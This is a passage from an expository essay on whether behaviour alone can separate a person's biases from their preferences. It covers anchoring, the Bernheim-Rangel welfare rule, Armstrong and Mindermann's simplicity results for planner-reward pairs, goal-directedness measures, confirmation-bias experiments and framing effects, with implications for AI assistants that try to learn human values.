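The rule is easy to apply to the shopper. The chocolates are worth $20 to her in the formula, and she names ¾ × 20 + ¼n after hearing the number n. If n can be anything from 0 to 99, her price ranges from $15 to $39.75. Suppose she buys whenever the shop asks less than the price she would name. At $12 she always buys, so by the rule buying is better for her. At $45 she never buys, so keeping her money is better. At $25 she buys if the number is above 40 and refuses otherwise, so the rule gives no answer.

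It gives no answer at $35 either. Her choices are not enough to show that she overpays by $15, as one friend thinks, or that she pays exactly what she wants, as the other thinks. But if the shop loses her box and offers her money instead, more than $39.75 is certainly enough, because she would always accept it, and less than $15 is certainly too little, because she would always refuse it.

The range of prices over which the rule gives no answer shrinks as the anchor loses influence. If the anchor had a weight of only 5 per cent, her prices would run from $19 to $23.95. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that the rule comes close to the standard theory of rational choice when people depart from that theory only slightly. Openly random numbers may have little effect on what people pay with their own money, so the rule could work quite well for real shoppers.

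Even this cautious rule depends on a normative assumption. If we counted "chocolates bought after hearing 80" and "chocolates bought after hearing 20" as different goods, her choices would never conflict, but we could learn nothing from them about chocolates in general. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice for her. The colour of a car would, so it counts as part of the good, but the moment at which she chooses would not. They add that treating an arbitrary number as part of the goods seems to defy common sense. That is surely right, but that judgement relies on the same knowledge of people that we use to tell a random number from a percentage of cocoa.

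### When the rule says too little

Infante and colleagues call the basic rule "rather unhelpful", and Bernheim and Rangel accept that it can leave much undecided when choices conflict severely. Present bias is an example. Suppose a woman gives full weight to today and 95 per cent weight to every later day, and correctly foresees that she will do the same tomorrow. If she could commit herself now, she would take a reward of 200 in a month over a reward of 100 today, since 0.95 × 200 = 190. But if someone could offer her a new temptation every day, she might foresee that she would give in and take the 100 at once.

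Because the rule counts choices made under every possible sequence of offers, it multiplies a delayed reward by 0.95 for each day of waiting. A reward of 200 after 13 days is better than 100 today, since 0.95¹³ × 200 is about 103. After 14 days the figure is about 98, and the rule does not rank the two. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with numbers like these the rule may help with short delays but not with saving for retirement.

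To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel propose leaving out choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain, who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. If a pedestrian didn't notice a bus, stepping in front of it is poor evidence of what he wanted, so an adviser should look instead at what he does when he is paying attention. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if the person misunderstood her options when she made it and it conflicts with choices she made without such a misunderstanding. To detect misunderstandings, they would use evidence such as a test of what the person knew, or her statement that she had missed something.

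People who hold this view don't think that asking people which of their choices they stand by can separate bias from preference. The answer is another choice, made in another situation, and it may conflict with the others. Giving the answer priority would require a reason, and asking them to choose again would repeat the problem.

The proposal would help with shoppers who think the anchor is informative. An adviser could leave out the choices they made while believing this and keep the ones they made after learning that the number meant nothing. But suppose a shopper knows the number is random, knows what is in the box, and still names $35 after hearing 80. She hasn't misunderstood her options, so the proposal gives the adviser no reason to leave out her choice.

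An adviser who wants an answer anyway has to decide which numbers distort her judgement. The table shows how this decision affects his advice when the chocolates cost $25.

| Choices he counts | Her prices | Advice at $25 |
|---|---|---|
| After any number from 0 to 99 | $15.00 to $39.75 | None |
| After numbers up to 50 | $15.00 to $27.50 | None |
| After numbers up to 30 | $15.00 to $22.50 | Keep the money |
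| After numbers from 60 to 99 | $30.00 to $39.75 | Buy |

Her behaviour is the same in every row. An adviser who thinks high numbers inflate her offers will tell her to keep her money, and one who thinks low numbers depress them will tell her to buy. Each adviser has made a judgement about bias by deciding which of her choices to leave out.

Bernheim and Rangel's own test requires a more modest judgement, because we can often find out whether someone knew a fact. But people overlook most facts about most things they buy. A customer who doesn't read the ingredients on a packet of biscuits may have missed something important to her, or she may not care what is in them. To decide whether her ignorance disqualifies her choice, we need some idea of what she wants.

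### Errors that everyone recognises

Defenders of the ordinary distinction between wants and mistakes can point to clear cases. The diner who ate a spoonful of wasabi because she took it for avocado cream made a mistake, and she would readily agree that she did. So did someone who misread a label and bought salt instead of sugar. It would be strange to say that "mistake" is only one useful description of these acts among others.

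Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. For example, energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and many customers fail to find the cheapest. It seems safe to assume that these customers would rather pay less. Infante and colleagues think this case is easy because price gives the tariffs an objective ranking, which cake and fruit lack.

The wasabi has no objective ranking either, since some people like it. That case is easy because the diner had a false belief about what was on her spoon and can say what she would have done without it. So doubts about Joe's preferences don't apply to every mistake, and a theory that says people never choose wrongly by their own standards would be hard to believe.

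The anchored shopper is only partly like the diner. If a friend tells her that the number came from a random device and raised her offer, she may well agree that it shouldn't have. But the diner also knows that she would otherwise have left the wasabi alone, while the shopper may know that $35 was wrong and still have no idea what price she should have named.

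## Does the simplest explanation pick out the right one?

One false belief easily explains the behaviour of the diner who mistook wasabi for avocado cream. If she then grimaced and asked for water, someone who says she got what she wanted must also assume that she likes grimacing. Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations for the same facts, a rule known as *Occam's razor*. If the rule worked for human behaviour in general, an observer could use it to choose among the compatible decompositions without assuming anything about wants or mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't work, but they prove only part of their case.

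### Measuring simplicity

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin flips almost always have high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly the whole list.

A preference for short programs normally solves problems like the one in Theorem 1. Suppose an observer has seen the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8. If he treats every continuation as equally likely, he cannot use the first four numbers to predict the fifth. Mathematicians call results of this kind *no-free-lunch theorems*. He can avoid this problem by giving shorter explanations more weight, for example by halving the weight for every extra bit (binary digit) in the program. "Count up in twos" then gets far more weight than "count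 up in twos as far as 8, then say 57". An explanation 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

Philosophers still disagree about what justifies preferring simpler explanations. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reject a recent claim that methods favouring the most complex hypotheses would learn as efficiently as simplicity-seeking methods. They see simplicity-seeking methods as practical tools for learning and think it is a mistake to judge these methods as a failed justification of Occam's razor. An observer can test such a tool on the next number in a sequence, but not on the shopper's next price.

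Here are four pairs that fit her prices, where V is what the chocolates are worth to her, n is the anchor and a is the price she names:

| Account | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Find the price with the highest reward, then move a quarter of the way to n | −(a − V)² |
| Taste | Find the price with the highest reward | −(a − V)² − ⅓(a − n)² |
| Indifferent | Name ¾V + ¼n | 0 |
| Greedy | Find the price with the highest reward | 1 if a = ¾V + ¼n, otherwise 0 |

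The indifferent pair is the shortest. The bias and taste accounts are longer, and which of them is shorter depends on notation, namely whether "move a quarter of the way to n" takes more symbols than "− ⅓(a − n)²". In this small example, the razor favours a shopper who wants nothing and gives little basis for choosing between the two accounts that people take seriously.

The example is easy because a short formula gives all her prices. No such formula exists for everything a person does, so the general argument has to work even though the shortest program is unknown.

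### What the propositions establish

Armstrong and Mindermann convert any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a planner that always returns it, and adding a reward of zero completes the indifferent pair. Alternatively, a few instructions turn the policy into a reward of 1 for following it, and adding the greedy planner completes the greedy pair. In most programming languages, the greedy planner needs only a loop over the possible actions and a comparison with the best one so far. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward then gives the anti-greedy pair.

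Let c be the most bits that any of these conversions can add. For every compatible pair (p, R),

K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Since this is true of the shortest compatible pair too, the indifferent pair lies within c bits of the minimum. The same reasoning covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and together these results make up Proposition 7.

Proposition 8 concerns the planner-reward pair that people would endorse. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward converts this pair into another, and a second reversal restores the original, so neither pair's description can be more than c bits longer than the other's. A description of a man who enjoys exercise and plans well is therefore about as complex as a description of one who hates exercise and always acts against his own wishes.

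Both propositions assume a "reasonable" programming language. Changing the language alters complexities by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as one likes. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the endorsed pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. The simplest pair would then be the right one, but only because the inventor built that answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of their conversions adds more than c bits, and reasonable if c seems low enough. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

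An ordinary language would probably pass with a c of around a thousand bits, roughly two lines of text. Although that is short next to a program for everything a person does, a thousand bits make an enormous difference if each bit halves an explanation's weight. If the endorsed pair were the shortest of all and the indifferent pair were 1,000 bits longer, the razor would all but exclude the indifferent pair. If the endorsed pair were 50,000 bits above the minimum, the razor would all but exclude it. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with either situation.

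A reviewer of the version that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted in 2018 had a related complaint, that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with the constant. The reviewer asked how large the constant could be.

The pair with reversed signs may be only slightly longer than the right one, and it may even be shorter. Engineers often describe a machine as minimising a cost. In a language built around costs, "minimise the cost" is one minus sign shorter than "maximise minus the cost". Read as a planner and a reward, the shorter version describes someone who wants the cost to be high but always picks the action that makes it lowest.

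### The part that is a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that the razor fails also requires the endorsed pair to be well above the minimum complexity. They state this as Conjecture 9 and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

They first argue that the endorsed pair contains a lot of detail. It has to imply not just that anchoring exists, but how far each number moves each person's price for each product. It also lets us compute her regret in every situation, and for a real person the table of those regrets would be long and irregular. For each degenerate pair, every entry in the table is the same. They suggest that separating wants from mistakes feels easy, as social skills do, because people do both well without being able to write down how.

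There is a second argument that this detail takes more bits than the policy already contains. People disagree about what is rational, so anyone who writes down one particular division has to make choices that the policy doesn't settle, and recording those choices takes extra bits.

Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, but none of their proposals has won general acceptance. Armstrong and Mindermann think this failure suggests, but does not prove, that no simple method exists.

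The submitted version of the paper made the second point a formal assumption, with a specific number of extra bits. The reviewer objected that the paper hadn't justified the assumption and that the number looked contrived. After reading the response to the review, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

### The case that the endorsed pair is the shortest

The critic whose suggestion led Armstrong to describe the division as a stance thought all this evidence was consistent with the opposite conjecture, that the endorsed pair is the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy. If the shortest program for the policy runs the right planner on the right reward, each degenerate pair contains that program plus a wrapper, so it is slightly longer. A search that tried programs in order of length would then reach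 the endorsed pair first.

A table of a perfect chess player's move in every position would be impossibly long. A program containing the rules, a reward for winning and an instruction to search every line of play would be far shorter. So the shortest description of the player's behaviour may well include the player's goal.

The critic answered the three arguments in turn. The endorsed pair may be very complex, but that doesn't matter if the shortest program for the policy is equally complex. The pair may also contain information that the policy lacks without being longer than the policy's shortest program. In a deterministic universe, for example, the true laws of physics and the starting conditions imply what would have happened if things had begun differently. We can't learn this from a bare record of events, yet the laws and starting conditions may be the shortest way to produce that record.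 The search for the pair may be long, but physicists haven't finished their search either, and few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

The critic's broader objection was that the argument proves too much. We can describe the history of the universe as laws applied to starting conditions, just as we describe a policy as a planner applied to a reward. This division has degenerate versions too. The universe might have started as an empty void, with a single law that everything then happens exactly as it did. Or the starting conditions might contain the whole of history, with laws that do nothing. Each version can use the shortest program for the true history, so each is almost as short as the real physics.

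### Does the comparison with physics hold?

Physicists, however, can often ignore the ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but this is harmless, since both make the same predictions. Only someone who cared about the angels would act differently on the two theories. An assistant that tries to serve a person is always in that position, because it needs to know what the person wants as well as what they will do.

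The same point answers the critic's objection to Proposition 8. He argued that any theory can be altered in two ways that cancel out, so if the razor can't distinguish a pair from its sign-reversed twin, it should fail everywhere. But a physicist who chooses the altered theory loses only some elegance, whereas someone who acts on the sign-reversed preferences gives the person the opposite of what she wants.

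The critic had a reasonable reply to the first difference. Physicists also ask what would have happened in other circumstances, for instance whether anyone would have launched a missile if the launch codes had been posted online. On the theory with the empty void and the single law, changing the starting conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would not have led to a launch. Physicists need the right division between starting conditions and laws to answer such questions.

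Another reader pointed out a difference that seems more important. A physicist can test the same law from many starting points, for example by dropping a ball from ten heights. A planner turns a reward function into a whole policy, and each person supplies only one example of this, with the reward hidden. To get more examples, the observer has to assume that different people share a planner, or that he already knows what some of them want. Shah and colleagues' program needed such assumptions. The comparison with physics therefore shows that a division can be both real and simple, but it gives little reason to expect that a search for short programs would find the division between planner and reward.

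### Does a list of biases make the program longer?

In his main reply, which was about the table of regrets, Armstrong compared the two kinds of pair to compressed files. One unpacks into the policy alone, and the other into the policy and a large, irregular list of biases. Unless the list follows from the policy in some simple way, the second file has to be larger. The critic replied that this assumes what is in dispute, because the list does follow simply if the shortest program for the policy already contains the right planner and reward.

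Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but took the lack of a known simple method as evidence against it. That evidence is weak, because nobody has the shortest program for any person's behaviour to test a method on. But the critic hasn't shown that the endorsed pair is the shortest either, and he ended up suspecting that the razor was insufficient.

Their exchange also suggests how much information an observer would have to add if the endorsed pair were only near the minimum length. If a thousand programs no longer than the endorsed pair generate the policy, picking one of them takes log₂ 1,000 bits, or about ten. A normative assumption of ten bits would be very short, but the observer would still need to know which ten bits to add.

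Armstrong thought that two bits would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would take their place. For example, if we rule out a reward of zero, the indifferent planner also fits a person who wants only to wear hats, and specifying that desire makes the program only slightly longer. If we rule out hats too, the same problem arises with gloves.

He conceded that the division is simple for someone who already has a human understanding of other minds. One could build that understanding into the programming language, and the endorsed pair might become short. But the language would then contain the normative assumptions that the razor was supposed to replace.

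The simplest explanation sometimes seems to identify what a person wants. Suppose a man gives little to the poor, gives it where others can see, and never checks whether it helps. He may care about the poor but have several separate failings, or he may only want people to think that he cares. The critic noted that the second explanation is much simpler and that many of us would accept it for that reason. The same reasoning is less attractive for a man who smokes every day and wishes he could quit, since the simplest explanation is that he wants to smoke.

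### Penalising slow or lopsided explanations

Program length may be the wrong measure of simplicity. The critic worried about a program that simulates an entire universe until some beings in it write down the person's policy, then reads the policy off. Such a program may be very short, but it would take an extremely long time to run, and no brain could work like that.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a measure that counts time as well:

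length of planner + length of reward + log(running time)

This penalises the flaming letters and a planner that searches every line of play in chess. It doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which never uses the reward and so runs as fast as the policy.

The greedy planner is slower because it has to run the policy once for each possible action to see which one earns the reward. With 128 actions, it takes 128 times as long, which adds 7 bits if the logarithm is to base 2. The penalty could be much larger if the measure counted running time instead of its logarithm. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this penalty by letting the planner read the reward's source code. The planner detects that the reward is only the policy in a wrapper, and runs the policy once. They only sketch the proof. Their result leaves the critic's conjecture open in a new form, since the endorsed pair might still be the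 best one when running time counts.

Limiting the complexity of only one component doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has nearly the simplest planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an observer can then split the situations into two groups and use a different degenerate account for each. For example, he could say that Omar walks mechanically on dry mornings and wants to do exactly what he does on wet ones. By choosing the split, the observer can divide the complexity between planner and reward however he likes. The sign-reversed twin also meets the requirement, because its planner and reward are each about as complex as the originals.

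The requirement is also hard to justify. Someone could have simple wants and complicated failings, or the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann say most such suggestions they had heard came from a desire to avoid their result, not from any theory of planners and rewards.

### Requiring the planner to succeed

People usually get at least some of what they want, so an observer might require the planner to earn much more reward than random behaviour would. This requirement excludes the anti-greedy pair and the sign-reversed twin, which simplicity can't do, according to Proposition 8. It also excludes the indifferent pair, since all behaviour earns the same when every reward is zero. The greedy pair still meets the requirement, because a person who wants only to do what she does gets everything she wants.

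The observer can rule out the greedy pair by also requiring a simple reward function, because a reward for following the whole policy is about as complex as the policy itself. The reader who proposed this combination soon saw a weakness in it. It tends to find simple goals that are useful for achieving many others. For example, the observer might conclude that a woman who saves for her children's education, a house and her old age wants money for its own sake.

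Success is also a poor guide to what people want when they misunderstand the effects of their actions. Suppose a patient takes a popular remedy without knowing that it makes her illness worse. Her health ends up worse than if she had chosen at random, so the test rejects the explanation that she wants to be well and easily accepts the explanation that she wants to be ill.

The two requirements can also conflict. If the anchor is a taste, the shopper gets exactly what she wants, but her reward has an extra term. If it is a bias, her reward is simpler, but she gets less of it. An observer who gives more weight to success will call the anchor a taste, and one who gives more weight to a simple reward will call it a bias. He can't learn the right weights from her prices.

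A different restriction allows rewards to depend only on the state of the world, not on the person's actions. This excludes a reward for following the policy, and perhaps a liking for naming numbers near the anchor. But it also excludes the enjoyment a man gets from dancing, unless the observer counts the movement of his feet as part of the state of the world.

### Measures of goal-directedness

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy combines success and simplicity in one measure. Suppose a person has some goal and some beliefs about the world. We look for the shortest program that would achieve the goal at least as well as she does, given those beliefs. Her score is

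length of that program − length of the goal − complexity of the beliefs

and we choose the goal and beliefs that make it highest. If her goal takes 5,000 bits to state, her beliefs take 15,000, and nothing shorter than 100,000 bits would do as well, she scores 80,000. A high score means that describing her by her goal compresses her behaviour a great deal.

No degenerate pair scores well. If the goal gives everything a value of zero, a program that does nothing succeeds as well as she does. If the goal is to follow her policy, it takes about as many bits to state as the policy, so the score after subtraction is small. If she always does the worst thing by her own goal, almost any program does at least as well, so the measure also excludes the sign-reversed pair.

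The measure can give low scores to agents that search for good actions. The perfect chess player scores close to zero, because a program that searches every line of play is short. A reader raised a similar objection in the discussion of Kosoy's *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*. Kosoy replied that she expects the version based on length alone to be only a toy model, and that a realistic version would also penalise computing time. Under that version, a player who finds good moves quickly could score highly.

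Kosoy conjectured that an agent with a high enough score has an essentially unique goal. Another reader suggested a counterexample in which the goal changes only in situations the agent never reaches. For example, a Go program that values some strange position at −1.01 instead of −1 should still play the same winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as she had stated it, and listed possible repairs. A further counterexample used an agent with a very simple policy, but its proposer found it harder to construct one for the complex agents that the conjecture is really about.

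Even a repaired conjecture might not separate a person's biases from her goals. Kosoy hopes to treat someone as doing the best she can with limited computing power, and to work out what she would do with more. That approach suits a shopper who stays near the anchor because thinking is tiring. But if she would stay near it even with unlimited time to think, the method would presumably treat the anchor as part of her goal.

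*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes another measure, adapted from inverse reinforcement learning, that can score behaviour against a known utility function or a class of them. An observer using it to infer what someone wants must first decide which utility functions to include. If he includes one with a liking for anchors, he again faces the same two accounts of the shopper's behaviour.

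### What depends on the brain

Propositions 7 and 8 are mathematical results that hold for a person, a thermostat or a chess program, given a reasonable language. Whether Conjecture 9 is true of people depends largely on how brains produce behaviour. If a brain stores how much a person wants various outcomes, and a separate process looks for ways to get them, a short program for the behaviour would probably contain something similar, and the endorsed pair could be close to the minimum complexity. If behaviour instead comes from thousands of habits and reflexes that no common set of wants controls, a short program might contain no reward function, and anyone who wanted one would have to add it.

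Most participants in the discussion leaned towards the second picture. One said he would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove their behaviour. The critic expected a mature science of the mind to find many components, followed by a philosophical argument about which ones an assistant should respect and which it should correct. Nobody can settle the matter by calculation, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

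Even the shortest program wouldn't remove the problem of signs. An observer who read it might find a quantity that the person's behaviour always reduces, but he would still have to decide whether it was a cost she successfully avoids or a good she always fails to get.

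## Can new situations separate bias from preference?

An observer who can't learn what the shopper wants from her prices, or from the shortest description of them, could watch her in a new situation, such as one where she chooses whether to hear the anchor. She might be glad to hear it if she enjoys staying near the last number she heard, but might want to avoid it if it distorts her offers.

### Choosing whether to hear the number

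Suppose a seller is about to read out a random number, and the shopper can first buy a pair of earplugs. As before, the chocolates are worth $20 to her, and she names $35 if she hears 80. In the toy pricing model, hearing 80 lowers her reward by 225 points if the anchor is a bias and by 900 if it is a taste. Under the random-price procedure, with prices spread evenly from $0 to $100, 200 points are worth one dollar. Avoiding the 80 is therefore worth about $1.13 to a shopper who knows she has the bias, and $4.50 to one who has the taste. It is worth more to the shopper with the taste because her reward also penalises the gap between her price and the number, and includes no benefit from hearing it.

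The observer might try to tell the shoppers apart by how much they would pay for the earplugs. But he can also assume that the shopper with the taste gets a thrill of any size from hearing the number, without changing her prices.

| Account | Thrill at hearing 80 | What she would pay | If a friend then talks her down to $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias she knows about | None | $1.13 to avoid it | She gains $1.13 |
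| Taste | None | $4.50 to avoid it | She loses $1.50 |
| Taste | 675 points | $1.13 to avoid it | She loses $1.50 |
| Taste | 2,000 points | $5.50 to hear it | She loses $1.50 |

A thrill of 675 points makes the taste account match the bias account when the number is 80. The observer can make them match at every number by setting the thrill to three sixteenths of the squared distance between the number and her valuation. This is an odd taste, but it fits both her prices and her spending on earplugs.

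If the observer assumes that she chooses rationally about the earplugs, he learns whether to keep the number from her, but not whether $35 is a mistake once she has heard the number. The assumption may also be false. She may listen out of a curiosity she later regrets, or turn down free earplugs because she doesn't know that the number affects her.

In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, Armstrong gives an artificial agent a similar choice. The agent has an anchoring bias, but only sometimes knows that the number will affect its later behaviour. When it knows, it blocks its future self from seeing the number; otherwise it lets the number through. Armstrong thinks this justifies calling the anchoring a bias, since the agent opposes the effect in itself. When a reader suggested that there may be no fact about whether some drives are values or biases, Armstrong agreed that this was true in principle,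 but thought we could make some good judgements in practice.

Blocking the number is weak evidence of bias, because a shopper with a simple taste for anchors would buy earplugs too. The change in behaviour is better evidence, because a perfect planner with that taste would know about it and block the number every time. The observer could keep the taste account by adding a thrill that appears only when the agent is unaware of the effect, but few people would find the result believable.

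### Trades that lose money for certain

Economists and philosophers often try to expose irrationality with a *money pump*, a series of trades that is certain to lose a person money. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) describes the standard case, in which someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. A trader can get her to pay for each swap until she has what she started with.

A trader could exploit the anchored shopper in a similar way if the lowest price she would accept for the chocolates follows the same formula as the highest price she would pay. The trader reads out 80 and sells her the box for $34, then reads out 0 and buys it back for $16. She loses $18 each round and ends up without the chocolates.

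This may not prove that the shopper made a mistake. A reader of *Normative assumptions*, a post about how people tell bias from preference, pointed out that any money pump could be rational for someone who enjoys the choices. If the shopper loves anchoring on numbers, she may be paying $18 for entertainment. Similarly, an observer who didn't know that people enjoy films might think a cinema was pumping money out of its regular customers.

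The post describes someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. A trader could charge her a little for each swap, twice a day, and nobody would call her irrational, because we think the time of day matters to what people want to eat. We don't think a random number matters to what chocolates are worth, but we can't establish that from the losses alone. EJT argues on the Alignment Forum that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that might be false. In the shopper's case, the trader has to assume that she cares only about money and chocolates.

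### A learner who misperceives what happens

An observer may learn more if he can change what happens to a person. Biechy and colleagues study this with a learner like the diner who remembers a third of her bad meals as good. The learner chooses among options that each succeed with a fixed probability she doesn't know. She updates her beliefs correctly on whatever she thinks she saw, and her chance of picking an option equals the probability she currently gives to its being the best. The observer sees only her choices.

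Let u be the chance that she registers a success as a success, and v the chance that she registers a failure as a success. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, it seems to her to succeed with probability

uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, options that succeed 80 and 50 per cent of the time seem to her to succeed 74 and 50 per cent of the time. She therefore chooses exactly as an accurate learner would if the true rates were 74 and 50 per cent.

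Biechy and colleagues prove this round by round. The two learners start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to pick each option. If they pick the same option, they are equally likely to record a success. Their beliefs after the first round therefore follow the same distribution, so their second choices do too, and the same argument applies to every later round.

In this example the misperception does little harm. Whenever u is greater than v, the better option still looks better, and she gradually comes to favour it. But if u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, her 80 per cent option looks like 40 per cent and her 50 per cent option looks like 55, so she comes to favour the worse one. A friend should send her back to the 80 per cent option. An accurate learner whose options really succeed 40 and 55 per cent of the time makes the same choices, but the friend should leave her alone.

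Biechy and colleagues simulated six versions of this problem, including one with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8. Even after 500 choices, neither trained classifiers nor an estimate of the best possible rule could identify biased learners better than chance. In a further simulation, an observer who could also see the real outcomes gradually worked out which learner was biased.

### Making an option fail

Someone with confirmation bias recognises every success, but the more confident she is in an option, the larger the share of its failures she mistakes for successes. In one simulation, a learner who expects an option to succeed half the time mistakes three quarters of its failures for successes, rising to 99 per cent if she expects it to succeed nine times in ten.

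Biechy and colleagues prove that such a learner can get stuck on an inferior option forever if she starts out thinking it unlikely enough that an alternative is nearly perfect. Each apparent success makes her more confident, so her chance of leaving shrinks each round, fast enough that she has a positive probability of never leaving, even over endless rounds. In a simulation with four options, the best succeeded 80 per cent of the time, but the learners' starting beliefs favoured one that succeeded 50 per cent of the time. Of 4,000 biased learners, 1,824 got stuck on it. After 1,000 choices, the biased learners had lost about 17 times as much as accurate ones.

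Her confidence also makes her easier to detect if the observer can make an option fail. Suppose a woman expects a restaurant to please her 83 per cent of the time, and its two rivals 33 and 38 per cent. The observer arranges 16 bad meals in a row there. In the model, an accurate learner now expects a good meal there only 23 per cent of the time, while a learner who mistook all 16 for good ones expects one 95 per cent of the time. The observer then lets her choose freely and calls her biased if she goes back.

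In simulations with these starting beliefs, this rule was right 95 per cent of the time after about 16 forced failures, although the theorem guarantees success only after 260. A gentler version of the test never forces the learner to go to the restaurant, and spoils the meal only when she chooses to go. It took about 27 rounds, but accurate learners had fewer than 10 bad meals on average because they soon went elsewhere.

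These results are for an extreme bias. Under the simulation's formula, the learner would at first notice about one bad meal in 3,600. The table shows how many rounds the two versions of the test needed for 95 per cent accuracy when the bias was milder.

| Share of failures the biased learner notices at first | Observer makes her choose the option | Observer waits for her to choose it |
|---|---|---|
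| 1 in 3,600 | 16 | 27 |
| 1 in 12 | 18 | 34 |
| 1 in 9 | 24 | Not reached in 600 |

Someone who overlooks eight bad meals out of nine has a severe bias by ordinary standards, and the gentler test already fails for her.

The test can also fail completely when the misperception is constant. Suppose a diner never takes a bad meal for a good one but forgets a quarter of her good meals, so u = 0.75 and v = 0. A restaurant that pleases her 80 per cent of the time seems to please her 60 per cent of the time. Compare her with an accurate diner whose restaurant really pleases her 60 per cent of the time. If the observer spoils their meals, both diners register every spoiled meal as bad, so they react in the same way however many he spoils. If v is above zero, the biased diner remembers some of the spoiled meals as good, and her behaviour starts to differ. Biechy and colleagues don't work out which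 interventions would identify her. They also leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

### What the forced failures identify

The test assumes that a person fits one of two specific models, an accurate learner or a learner with confirmation bias, and shows which one. It doesn't show what she wants, because both models assume that she wants only successes.

Suppose a third diner remembers every meal correctly but is fond of the restaurant's owner. After 16 bad meals she puts the chance of a good one at only 23 per cent, and she goes back anyway. The observer calls her biased. The 95 per cent accuracy doesn't apply to her, because the simulation included nobody like her. The same is true of a diner who ignores the bad meals because she correctly suspects that someone has been tampering with her food. The observer could add both diners to the list of possible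 people and look for a test that separates them too, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, other pairs of planner and reward will always fit everything a diner does.

Biechy and colleagues say their guarantees hold only under the models they assume, and that real people's choices may come from habits, attitudes to risk, changing goals or strategic behaviour. They also think that 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive in practice, and that real systems should never fabricate outcomes. Their simulations haven't been checked against human behaviour.

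The result is still useful where the assumption about what a person wants is safe. If someone choosing between two routes to work only wants to arrive early, but keeps taking the one that makes her late, that is good evidence that she misjudges the route.

### The same choice under different frames

Economists vary the situation less intrusively, by comparing choices under different *frames*. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as which option is the default, that affects what people choose but not what they prefer. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much these comparisons can reveal about preferences even when each person chooses only once.

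In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers have to opt in, 40 per cent allow it. When they have to opt out, 65 per cent do. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change what customers want.
- The customers who see each default don't differ systematically, for example because the company assigned them at random.
- A customer who would make the same choice under both defaults wants what she chooses.
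- The default never pushes anyone away from itself.

The 40 per cent who opt in have chosen against the default, so they would also share their data if sharing were the default. The 35 per cent who opt out would refuse under either rule. The remaining 25 per cent follow whichever default they get. So 75 per cent of customers choose consistently, and about 53 per cent of those (40 ÷ 75) prefer to share. The preferences of the other 25 per cent are unknown, so anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent of all customers may want to share.

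Like the Bernheim-Rangel rule, this method uses only choices that stay the same when the frame changes. To learn about the people who follow the default, Goldin and Reck suggest changing how easily the default sways people without changing what they want. Suppose the company gives customers more time, and now 50 per cent opt in and 38 per cent opt out. The extra time has made consistent choosers of 13 per cent of customers, who previously followed the default. Ten of those 13 chose to share, so about 77 per cent of the people affected by the extra time prefer sharing. Applying that figure to the remaining followers requires the further assumption that they have similar preferences.

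Without the fourth assumption, most people could choose an option under every default even though most would prefer the alternative. Suppose 60 per cent of customers share their data when sharing is the default, and 60 per cent also share when it isn't. Perhaps only 20 per cent always share, while 40 per cent share only when it is the default and another 40 per cent only when it isn't. If everyone in the last two groups wants privacy, 80 per cent of customers prefer not to share.

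In the shopper's case, the first assumption is the problem. We could treat the random number as a frame, offer many shoppers the chocolates for $25, and read out 0 to half of them and 80 to the rest. Under the formula, a shopper buys after hearing 0 only if the chocolates are worth at least $33.33 to her, and refuses after hearing 80 only if they are worth less than $6.67. If the anchor is a bias, the method is right about both kinds of shopper. But if it is a taste, the number changes what a shopper wants to pay, so it isn't a frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who picks ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter because the season changes what she wants. Before using their method, someone must decide whether the random number also changes what people want.

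The third assumption can fail too, because people may make the same mistake under every frame. If customers wrongly believe that the company never passes on their data, many will share it under both defaults.

### When no number of frames is enough

Seeing one person choose under many frames should reveal more than seeing her choose once. Benkert and Netzer (2015) show in *Informational Requirements of Nudging* that how much more depends on how she makes mistakes. They ask when an adviser could work out the best frame for her from her choices. To give him the best chance, they assume he already knows her planner.

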